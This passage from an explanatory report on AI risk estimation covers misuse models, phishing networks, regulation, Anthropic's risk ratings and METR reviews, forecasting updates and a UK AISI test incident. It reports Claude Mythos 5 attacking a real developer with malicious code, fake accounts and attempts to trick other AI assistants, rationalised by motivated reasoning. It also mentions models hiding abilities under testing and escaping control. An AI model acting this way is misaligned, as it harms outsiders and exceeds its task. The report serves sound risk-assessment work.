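The invented model multiplies average probabilities as if the steps were unrelated. Suppose the 46% chance of success at each step is an average of two possibilities. There is a 20% chance that AI has some general ability, such as planning a long task well, that raises the chance of success at every step to 70%, and an 80% chance that it lacks this ability and the figure stays at 40%.

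Multiplying the averages gives a 2% chance that an attack succeeds. But the ability is either present at all five steps or absent from all five, so the correct figure is

(0.8 × 0.4^5) + (0.2 × 0.7^5) ≈ 0.042, or 4.2%.

The same ability might also attract more attackers, let each one work faster and let them reach richer victims. Suppose that with the ability there would be 700 attackers, each making 20 attempts and doing $4.5 million of harm per success. Without it, there would be 200 attackers, each making 5 attempts and doing $2 million of harm per success. The averages are still 300 attackers, 8 attempts and $2.5 million.

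| Assumption | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|
| No AI | $20 million |
| AI, with every quantity independent | $120 million |
| AI, with one ability affecting all five steps | $250 million |
| AI, with one ability affecting the steps, the number of attackers, their attempts and the harm | $2.1 billion |

The last three rows use the same averages, so an expert who checked each average separately would find nothing wrong. As with the two pumps, the difference comes entirely from the shared cause. The $2.1 billion figure also describes what would happen poorly, because there is an 80% chance that the harm stays at $20 million and a 20% chance that it reaches about $10.6 billion. A government would want to know both possibilities.

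In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues partly avoided this mistake. They asked experts to make every estimate for an AI with a given benchmark score, and to estimate each step's chance of success assuming the previous step had worked. Each run of the simulation used only one expert's values, which kept a pessimist's high estimates together. If a benchmark shows whether AI has the ability that the steps share, analysts can safely multiply the steps' probabilities. But neither of the study's two benchmarks tests the ability to deceive people, and some of the nine attacks begin with a deceptive email.

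### Networks of causes

A Bayesian network can also represent a shared cause. It is a diagram in which each circle represents an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects the probability of another. An analyst could draw one circle for AI's planning ability, with arrows to all five steps of the attack. When new evidence changes the probability of one quantity, a computer updates the rest.

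The cyber study used simple networks of this kind to estimate losses. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using larger ones to estimate the probability that AI crosses a threshold, a level of risk at which a company or government should act. The paper's example is AI changing attackers' methods faster than defenders can respond. Most companies define their thresholds with words such as "meaningful" and "significant", and treat a system as safe until it crosses a fixed line. A network could show how close the system is to that line.

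They illustrate the idea with phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal information or money. Their diagram connects factors such as AI's skill with language and the quality of email filters to whether an employee opens a malicious email. They also collected evidence for such a network. In one experiment, 54% of people clicked on links in emails that an automated system had researched and written for them, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. The same researchers found that an AI filter caught 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms.

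A small network built from these figures shows why analysts need to include the defence. If an attacker sends 1,000 AI-written emails and there is no filter, about 540 people click. With the filter, about 27 emails arrive and about 15 people click, far fewer than the 120 who would click on ordinary phishing without a filter. The network also works backwards. If half of the phishing emails that arrive are AI-written and an employee clicks on one, the chance that AI wrote it is

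0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12) ≈ 82%.

But an attacker could keep rewriting an email until it passed the filter, and the filter's makers would respond. A standard Bayesian network can't represent this contest, because its arrows can't form a loop. Large networks also require many probabilities. For a yes-or-no event with ten yes-or-no causes, experts might have to estimate 1,024 of them, one for each combination of causes.

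Jackson and colleagues present their network as an illustration and do not estimate how likely AI is to cross their threshold. They found plenty of evidence about phishing but no standard way to turn test results into probabilities. They also accept that a network can't determine how much risk is intolerable, which society has to decide.

### What the workshop left unsolved

Most current models treat their quantities as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say in the workshop paper is rarely justified. Accounting for correlations is hard because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of quantities. A model with n quantities has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five quantities have 10 pairs and ten have 45. The invented misuse model has eight quantities, counting the five steps separately, so it has 28 pairs. If experts have to guess every correlation, their guesses may add more uncertainty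 than they remove.

Analysts normally test a model against past events, but here they have only poor records of smaller incidents. Estimates of an attack's damage vary by source, and lists of software flaws rarely record whether an attacker used AI. Comparing against a world without AI is also getting harder, because attackers increasingly use AI in ways nobody can see.

The workshop participants worried that a benchmark can no longer distinguish a strong AI system from a stronger one once both solve every task. A risk model based on that benchmark then gives both the same estimate. They also worried that companies may tailor their systems to the tests, and that systems may recognise when they are being tested. This last possibility is a particular problem for this kind of model, because if a system hid its ability, the estimates for every step that depended on that benchmark would be too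 low.

Simulated experts are inexpensive and always available, so some participants were keen to find out how far analysts could trust them. But using AI to estimate the danger of AI is circular. A language model's answers reflect its training data, and a very capable system might have reasons to understate the risk. Agreement between simulated and human experts doesn't show that either group is right, because the human experts disagree widely.

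One partial remedy is to test single steps. In an uplift trial, researchers give some volunteers access to AI and compare their success rate with that of volunteers without it. Such a trial could check one of the estimates in a model, but it would need to be large. Researchers would need about 1,060 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 40% to 46% with the usual statistical test. Smaller trials would often miss an effect that, repeated over five steps, doubles the number of successful attacks.

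The workshop paper also recommends building several models with different assumptions. Two models might give different estimates of the total damage but identify the same safeguard as the one that would prevent the most, which may be enough to make a decision. This shared result is less reassuring if both models depend on the same benchmarks or experts.

Even a good model may be difficult for outsiders to check. A detailed account of how to carry out an attack could help attackers, so participants favoured publishing the general findings and sharing the details only with trusted technical bodies. The *Reactor Safety Study* was hard to trace even though it was public, and secrecy would add to that difficulty for AI risk models.

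### Which dangers the models cover

The nine cyber scenarios are the most developed application so far, and they cover only part of one danger. Because a model leaves out any scenario that nobody chose to include, Jackson and colleagues suggest treating many current totals as lower bounds. A company can't use a lower bound on risk to show that its system is safe. The cyber estimates also measure average harm in dollars. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that rare, enormous losses may contribute much of the expected harm and were hard for their experts to estimate.

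The scenario method is also meant for biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Biological weapons at least have a history, and the lack of recent attacks sets an upper limit on how often attacks happen without much help from AI. But there is no shared catalogue of an attacker's steps like the one for cyberattacks.

The models cover very little of the risk of losing control of AI. Analysts could replace the attackers with AI systems, and the attackers' attempts with a system's attempts to escape its operators' control. Laboratory trials could supply some of the rates, but not how often an escape would become a disaster, and there are no past cases to suggest which routes the analysts have missed. The workshop paper covers only some loss-of-control risks and says that a full list of scenarios is even harder to draw up than for cyberattacks. The available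 percentages for permanent human disempowerment still come from surveys, public statements and calculations like Carlsmith's.

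## What governments, companies and courts do with AI risk estimates

Governments, AI companies and campaigners already act on estimates of AI risk, and few of those estimates are probabilities. A company may want an estimate to justify releasing a model, while a regulator may only want to know which danger to examine first. These uses require different parts of the estimate to be right. The NRC made a similar distinction in 1979, when it let its staff use the Reactor Safety Study to rank accidents even though it no longer trusted the study's overall risk figure.

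| Use | Case | What the estimate has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Justify a decision | Anthropic's "very low" rating, in February 2026, for the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research | The overall level of risk |
| Set a limit | Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up its own research | Which side of the limit the company is on |
| Rank priorities | The EU's list of four risks that companies must always assess | Which dangers matter most |
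| Disclose | California's SB 53, which makes developers publish summaries of their assessments | Agreement between the public and private versions |
| Persuade | A lawsuit that cites an executive's figure of 25% | Very little, if the audience trusts the speaker |

### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models. In July 2025, independent experts finished a Code of Practice that describes how to meet those duties. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the experts call the Code a voluntary tool, so companies can comply in other ways.

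The Code requires every signatory to cover four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* called this a significant improvement, because Anthropic's policy did not address manipulation and Meta's left out loss of control. Regulators can draw up such a list without probability estimates, as long as they agree on which dangers deserve attention first.

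Signatories must then model how each risk could lead to harm and estimate its probability and severity. These steps are similar to those of a reactor study, but under the Code signatories can give the estimate as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, in words or numbers. An entry such as "unlikely, high impact" would be enough.

The methods must be at least "state of the art", unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not define this phrase for risk modelling and that experts disagree on what it should mean. A regulator would therefore struggle to show that a company had fallen short of the standard. If all the leading companies rate their models' risks in words, they can argue that this method is state of the art.

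California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition gives no figure for how likely the harm must be. The threshold for harm is far below the disasters that most AI surveys ask about, so a company could not comply by giving an estimate of the chance of human extinction.

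New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, likewise relies on published safety plans and incident reports. The version the legislature passed in June would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, another standard with no numerical threshold.

None of the three requires a numerical probability. The EU Code comes closest, since it calls for a probability but allows a word such as "low" instead of a number. California's law may even discourage numbers, because it forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that published a probability of 1 in 10,000 might have to defend it in court, but proving that "low" was false would be hard.

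### How Anthropic arrives at "low"

Anthropic publishes risk reports that rate each danger in words, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of them. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models "very low but not negligible". According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), this meant there was no "significant risk" of the models acting on their own in ways that would "contribute significantly" to a later catastrophe. This definition is still vague because it relies on the word "significant".

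The February 2026 report shows that the evidence given for a risk rating may support it only weakly. Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low, and supported this with a survey of people who used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey had too few respondents and too coarse a choice of answers to reveal much about the risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before automating it completely.

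METR would probably have rejected the "very low" rating on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the rating because its own tests had found the model incapable of such research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one of those fields. The safety argument for the RHIC collider was also flawed, but its conclusion held after others corrected the reasoning. Readers who saw only the rating in Anthropic's report would not have known that it needed more support than the report gave.

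Anthropic's second risk report covered February to July 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that two of its four risk ratings had risen, though neither went above "low". The rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, meaning that a model acts against its operators' intentions where it could do serious harm, rose from "very low" to "low". The rating for known chemical and biological weapons also rose, after Anthropic disclosed that a gap in one of its safeguards had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less sure of it because its models had reached the top of its best tests.

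Even good test results don't establish on their own that a risk is "low". Suppose testers put a model in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from other systems, and it uses passwords or files from outside in 3% of trials. That figure would be useful for comparing models. But to call the risk "low", somebody also has to judge how often the model will have such an opportunity in real use, whether a monitor will notice, and how much harm would follow. Those judgements are harder to make than the measurement, and the word "low" doesn't show how uncertain each of them is.

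No leading AI company appears to have published a probability of catastrophe for one of its models, or the highest probability it would tolerate. The NRC set such a limit for reactors when it adopted its safety goals. Without a limit, readers can't tell whether a risk described as "low" is acceptable.

### When the limit is a number

Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up the company's research. Each generation of models could help build the next, leaving less and less time to find out whether the last one was safe. In a public report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

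*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version Anthropic showed METR was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

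METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold. The public report was therefore misleading about the company's position relative to that threshold.

METR also made its own estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on this for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. The results depend heavily on the method:

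| Basis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same kind of analysis, including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

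The evaluators guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but Brinsa reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence. An employee who sets up ten experiments in a day may still have to wait for the computers to run them.

If the uncertainty in the benchmark index is log-normal, an estimate of 1.9 with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 leaves roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. The chance in July may have been lower, since these data run into the autumn. "Not yet by a factor of 2" describes the best estimate correctly but leaves out that the company might well have exceeded the limit. A numerical limit on something so hard to measure works better if the company also decides in advance how sure it must be that it is below the limit.

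Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a firmer view from Ajeya Cotra of METR. After reading the assessment and Anthropic's safety policy, Cotra thought the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about the acceleration but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

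The motive is reasonable, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could make the danger worse. But the redaction leaves readers in a worse position than the critics of the *Reactor Safety Study*. The Lewis panel could use the study's published figures to refute its claim about contaminated rivers. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check the redacted evidence in that way. METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

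Redactions do not always matter so much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the report. Such statements are valuable because they tell readers when missing evidence affects the conclusions.

The terms of these reviews have also changed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it made no redactions.

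In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to examine the private material and report their conclusions. Anthropic also gave the evaluators workspace and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings, but Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that it can't veto their conclusions.

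Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared such evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison a month before the scheme began. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, that METR had too few people, and that Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time.

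Harold Lewis faced a similar objection in 1978, when a member of his panel accepted a job at the NRC, and replied that people with experience of a subject could still be credible. METR has earned some of the same trust by criticising Anthropic's reports in public, in May and again in November. The point about authority is harder to answer, because METR has only the access that Anthropic chooses to give it, whereas a bank can't cancel its supervisor's legal powers.

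OpenAI's scheme is more limited. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the November pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the four organisations OpenAI chose (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's pledge.

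Two of the four have described their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of whether OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six spending four months studying whether models try to subvert their own controls. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly any limits OpenAI placed on its work. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported on 4 December that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that this might prevent a definitive finding.

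The Lewis panel's complaints about the outside review of Rasmussen's work provide a standard for judging both schemes.

| What the panel found lacking in 1975 | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | Eleven weeks for the study of acceleration | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Calculations that other specialists can trace | METR saw the data, but readers can't see most of the key evidence | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
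| Authors who respond to criticism | METR expected Anthropic to revise its February report after the review | OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a procedure for disputes |
| Reviewers with the money and expertise to check the work | Expert staff, free use of Anthropic's models, no payment | Expert staff working on OpenAI's premises |

Both schemes do better than the 1975 review on expertise, but neither does well on traceability. The Lewis report was so persuasive because committed critics and defenders of the study had signed the same findings, and both schemes lack that kind of agreement. METR's reports would convince more people if a sceptic of AI catastrophe and a campaigner for a pause had both seen the redacted evidence and agreed with METR's reading of it.

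### Executives' percentages in court

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. According to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026), they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models.

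Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) describes the complaint in more detail. It relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and challenges five practices:

- letting AI systems improve themselves
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- releasing systems that pose catastrophic risks
- releasing systems that hack other people's computers
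- releasing systems that can escape their developers' control

The plaintiffs also call this conduct a public nuisance. They cite statements by the companies' own leaders as evidence of the danger. Amodei said in 2025 that the future of AI had about a 25% chance of going "really, really badly". Altman said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and added that there would be great companies in the meantime.

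These quotations are better evidence of what the executives believed than of how large the risk is. A company can hardly call a danger unforeseeable after its chief executive has put it at one in four. But "really, really badly" is as vague as executives' other descriptions of disaster. A judge also couldn't use the figure to work out how much a freeze would help if developers in other countries carried on.

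The complaint is more convincing about hacking, because AI agents have already broken into other organisations' computers. A court could decide whether that was unlawful without any estimate of the chance of extinction. It would need much stronger evidence about the future to stop five companies from developing any new models.

Campaigners have their own reasons to simplify. The full headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) states as fact that the companies' systems "Proliferate Bioweapons and Cyberattacks". When Bot Mutiny described the case the day after the filing, no court had ruled on the allegations and no defendant had filed a response.

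A lawsuit can affect a company long before a judge considers any risk estimate. Florida sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September asked a court to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters the company had then paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place.

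### For and against a one-word rating

The best argument for describing AI risk in words rather than numbers is that it avoids implying knowledge that nobody has. The Lewis panel asked analysts not to quantify the unquantifiable, beyond giving bounds, and nobody has a tested method for calculating the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe. Newspapers would probably quote a figure without its error band, as happened with the summary of the *Reactor Safety Study*. A company might also adjust its assumptions until the figure looked acceptable. A long report can set out the reasoning that a percentage leaves out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, previously sceptical of these reports, values them for revealing alarming facts that Anthropic did not have to disclose.

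The lawsuit gives companies a less admirable reason to describe risk in words rather than numbers. A lawyer would find "low" much easier to defend than Amodei's 25% estimate, which is now in a legal complaint.

The case against words is partly arithmetic, because nobody can add them up. Suppose that five companies each publish a report every six months, and that every report for ten years rates the risk of catastrophe over the next six months as low. That makes 100 ratings. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe depends entirely on what "low" means:

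| If "low" means | Chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% |

Two readers could accept every report and still disagree completely about whether AI development should continue, if one takes "low" to mean 1 in 100,000 and the other takes it to mean 1 in 100. When Anthropic moved misalignment from "very low" to "low", outsiders couldn't tell whether it thought the risk had doubled or risen a hundredfold. The February rating was vague enough to stand after its own evidence failed, and a rating that vague is very hard to prove wrong with later events.

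Publishing a broad numerical range alongside the word would avoid much of this. For example, Anthropic could define "low" as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 over the next six months, and say which parts of that range depended on judgement. The range would still be a matter of opinion, but evaluators with access to the private evidence could say publicly whether they would have chosen the same range, without revealing the evidence.

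## How AI risk estimates change after incidents and surprises

An alarming incident is evidence of catastrophic risk only if it is likelier when the risk is high than when it is low. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, or odds of 5 to 95. An AI system then does something alarming, and the forecaster judges that this was twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. The odds become 10 to 95, and the estimate rises to

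10 / (10 + 95) ≈ 9.5%.

Statisticians call the factor of two a likelihood ratio. A ratio of ten would raise the estimate to about 34%. If the incident was equally likely in both worlds, the ratio is one and the estimate should stay at 5%, however frightening the incident was.

A forecaster who intends to raise the estimate after an incident must also be willing to lower it when none happens. Suppose the incident had an 80% chance of happening within a year in the dangerous world and a 40% chance in the safe one. A year without it multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.6, or one-third, and lowers the estimate from about 5% to 1.7%.

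Reactor analysts could use the gamma-Poisson rule to calculate how much an accident should change their estimates, but AI forecasters have to judge the likelihood ratio themselves. People who disagree about the risk often disagree about the ratio too.

Anyone updating a risk estimate after several incidents also has to judge whether the incidents are independent. Four independent incidents, each with a likelihood ratio of two, would raise an estimate of 5% to 46%, but four incidents with a single cause might count for little more than one. In September 2026 Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The same outside partner had built all four tests, and a misconfiguration had left each connected to the internet, so the open connections are not four independent warnings about AI. What the models did once they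 were online is better evidence, although it is not fully independent either, because one company had trained them all.

### Short-range forecasts and their results

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, but 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 forecasting tournament now have answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. On AI, both the superforecasters and the specialists expected slower progress than occurred. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

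| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence for trusting the specialists on AI. But all four depended on language models improving faster than expected, so the combined ratio may be closer to four.

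Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, especially the specialists. The specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Specialists may expect rapid progress in whatever technology they study, which would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen.

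Accuracy was not associated with estimates of long-term risk, as the correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant. Individual forecasters also failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The results therefore don't favour either the sceptics' figure for extinction or the specialists'. They are a weak test, though, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. More of the answers will be known in 2030.

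In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored a wider set of forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and advances they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

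Some forecasters outside the companies also expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, described AI automating AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted in the scenario. They later raised that figure to 75%.

### The revised dates of 2026

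The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts several times in 2026. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved the median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, the group moved its dates only slightly earlier (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

The largest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%.

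They all now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They define this as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo had expected it soonest, but had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at nearly every task before 2028.

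If a model gave a result less than a 4% chance and the result is right, that is a good reason to doubt the model. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3. If AI caused the same share of that speed-up, its contribution would be about 1.2, which would have been much less surprising. Lifland and colleagues also used several simpler methods, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But some of these methods rely on the same recent data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

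Other forecasters moved their dates by different amounts or started from later ones:

- The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*.
- The Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel in April and May about AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047, assuming that such AI arrives this century.
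- Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

The institute's panel answered months before METR published its estimate, and was asked about a different milestone, so the gap of about 20 years doesn't measure disagreement about the same evidence. Mowshowitz also thought many of the November revisions were overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. Anyone who had believed the companies should have revised little after reading METR's report.

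All these dates are for when AI will have certain abilities. Mowshowitz lists other things people might mean by a timeline, including when human decisions no longer matter and when everyone is dead. An earlier date for one of these doesn't necessarily make catastrophe more likely overall. Suppose the chance that superhuman AI arrives by 2030 rises from 40% to 70%, while the chance that it arrives by 2100 stays at 95%. If any catastrophe would follow soon after it arrives, the chance of catastrophe by 2100 need not rise.

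| | Old dates | Earlier dates, same danger | Earlier dates, less time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe if superhuman AI arrives | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 4% | 7% | 10.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 14.3% |

The earlier dates raise the estimate for 2100 only if they also leave people less prepared. Lifland and colleagues think they do, arguing that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe and that using an unsafe one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous.

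Surveys provide mixed evidence on whether experts associate faster AI progress with greater risk. The median risk estimate in Grace's surveys did not change when the expected date of human-level AI moved closer. But the institute's 2026 panel linked faster progress to greater danger, so its overall risk estimates should rise if its members now think rapid progress is more likely.

### A test that reached a real developer

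In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise. It created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. The maintainer refused the code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI (2026) found no real-world harm but called the episode "a serious incident".

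AISI's security staff discovered the problem when they saw data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. They reviewed 122 runs of the exercise and found 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. That is 21%, with a 95% range from about 11% to 35%.

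Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", so it may have thought they were part of the simulation. If so, the incident was evidence of a badly designed test and gave little evidence about whether a model would knowingly harm someone.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation at AISI by replaying the incident in a simulation. During a long task, software condenses the model's earlier work into a summary so that the model can continue. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added facts showing that the developer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

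With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But when the researchers let it continue, it pursued the attack in all 25 trials, even with 16 facts added. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 trials. Five of the six other models in the main comparison, all except Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm.

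Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking the developer was simulated. It often cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, and all 15 supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. They called this "motivated reasoning" and suspected that training had rewarded models for finishing tasks, but they didn't know enough about the training to confirm this.

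The replays make simple confusion a much less convincing explanation, so they probably justify a larger change in a risk estimate than the incident alone would. But they are evidence about only a narrow kind of failure, because the model was carrying out a hacking task people had given it, with its usual safeguards off, rather than pursuing a goal of its own.

Anthropic also changed its mind about similar incidents in its own tests. In July it had described three of the four as closer to operational failures than to model failures. After its own replays, it wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. It concluded that the models had reasoned with a bias towards continuing and had acted recklessly, but noted that they had stayed within their assigned tasks and had not tried to hide what they did.

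### Newer models and recognised tests

Järviniemi and colleagues then put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also read the models' reasoning to see why the models stopped when they did.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
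| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

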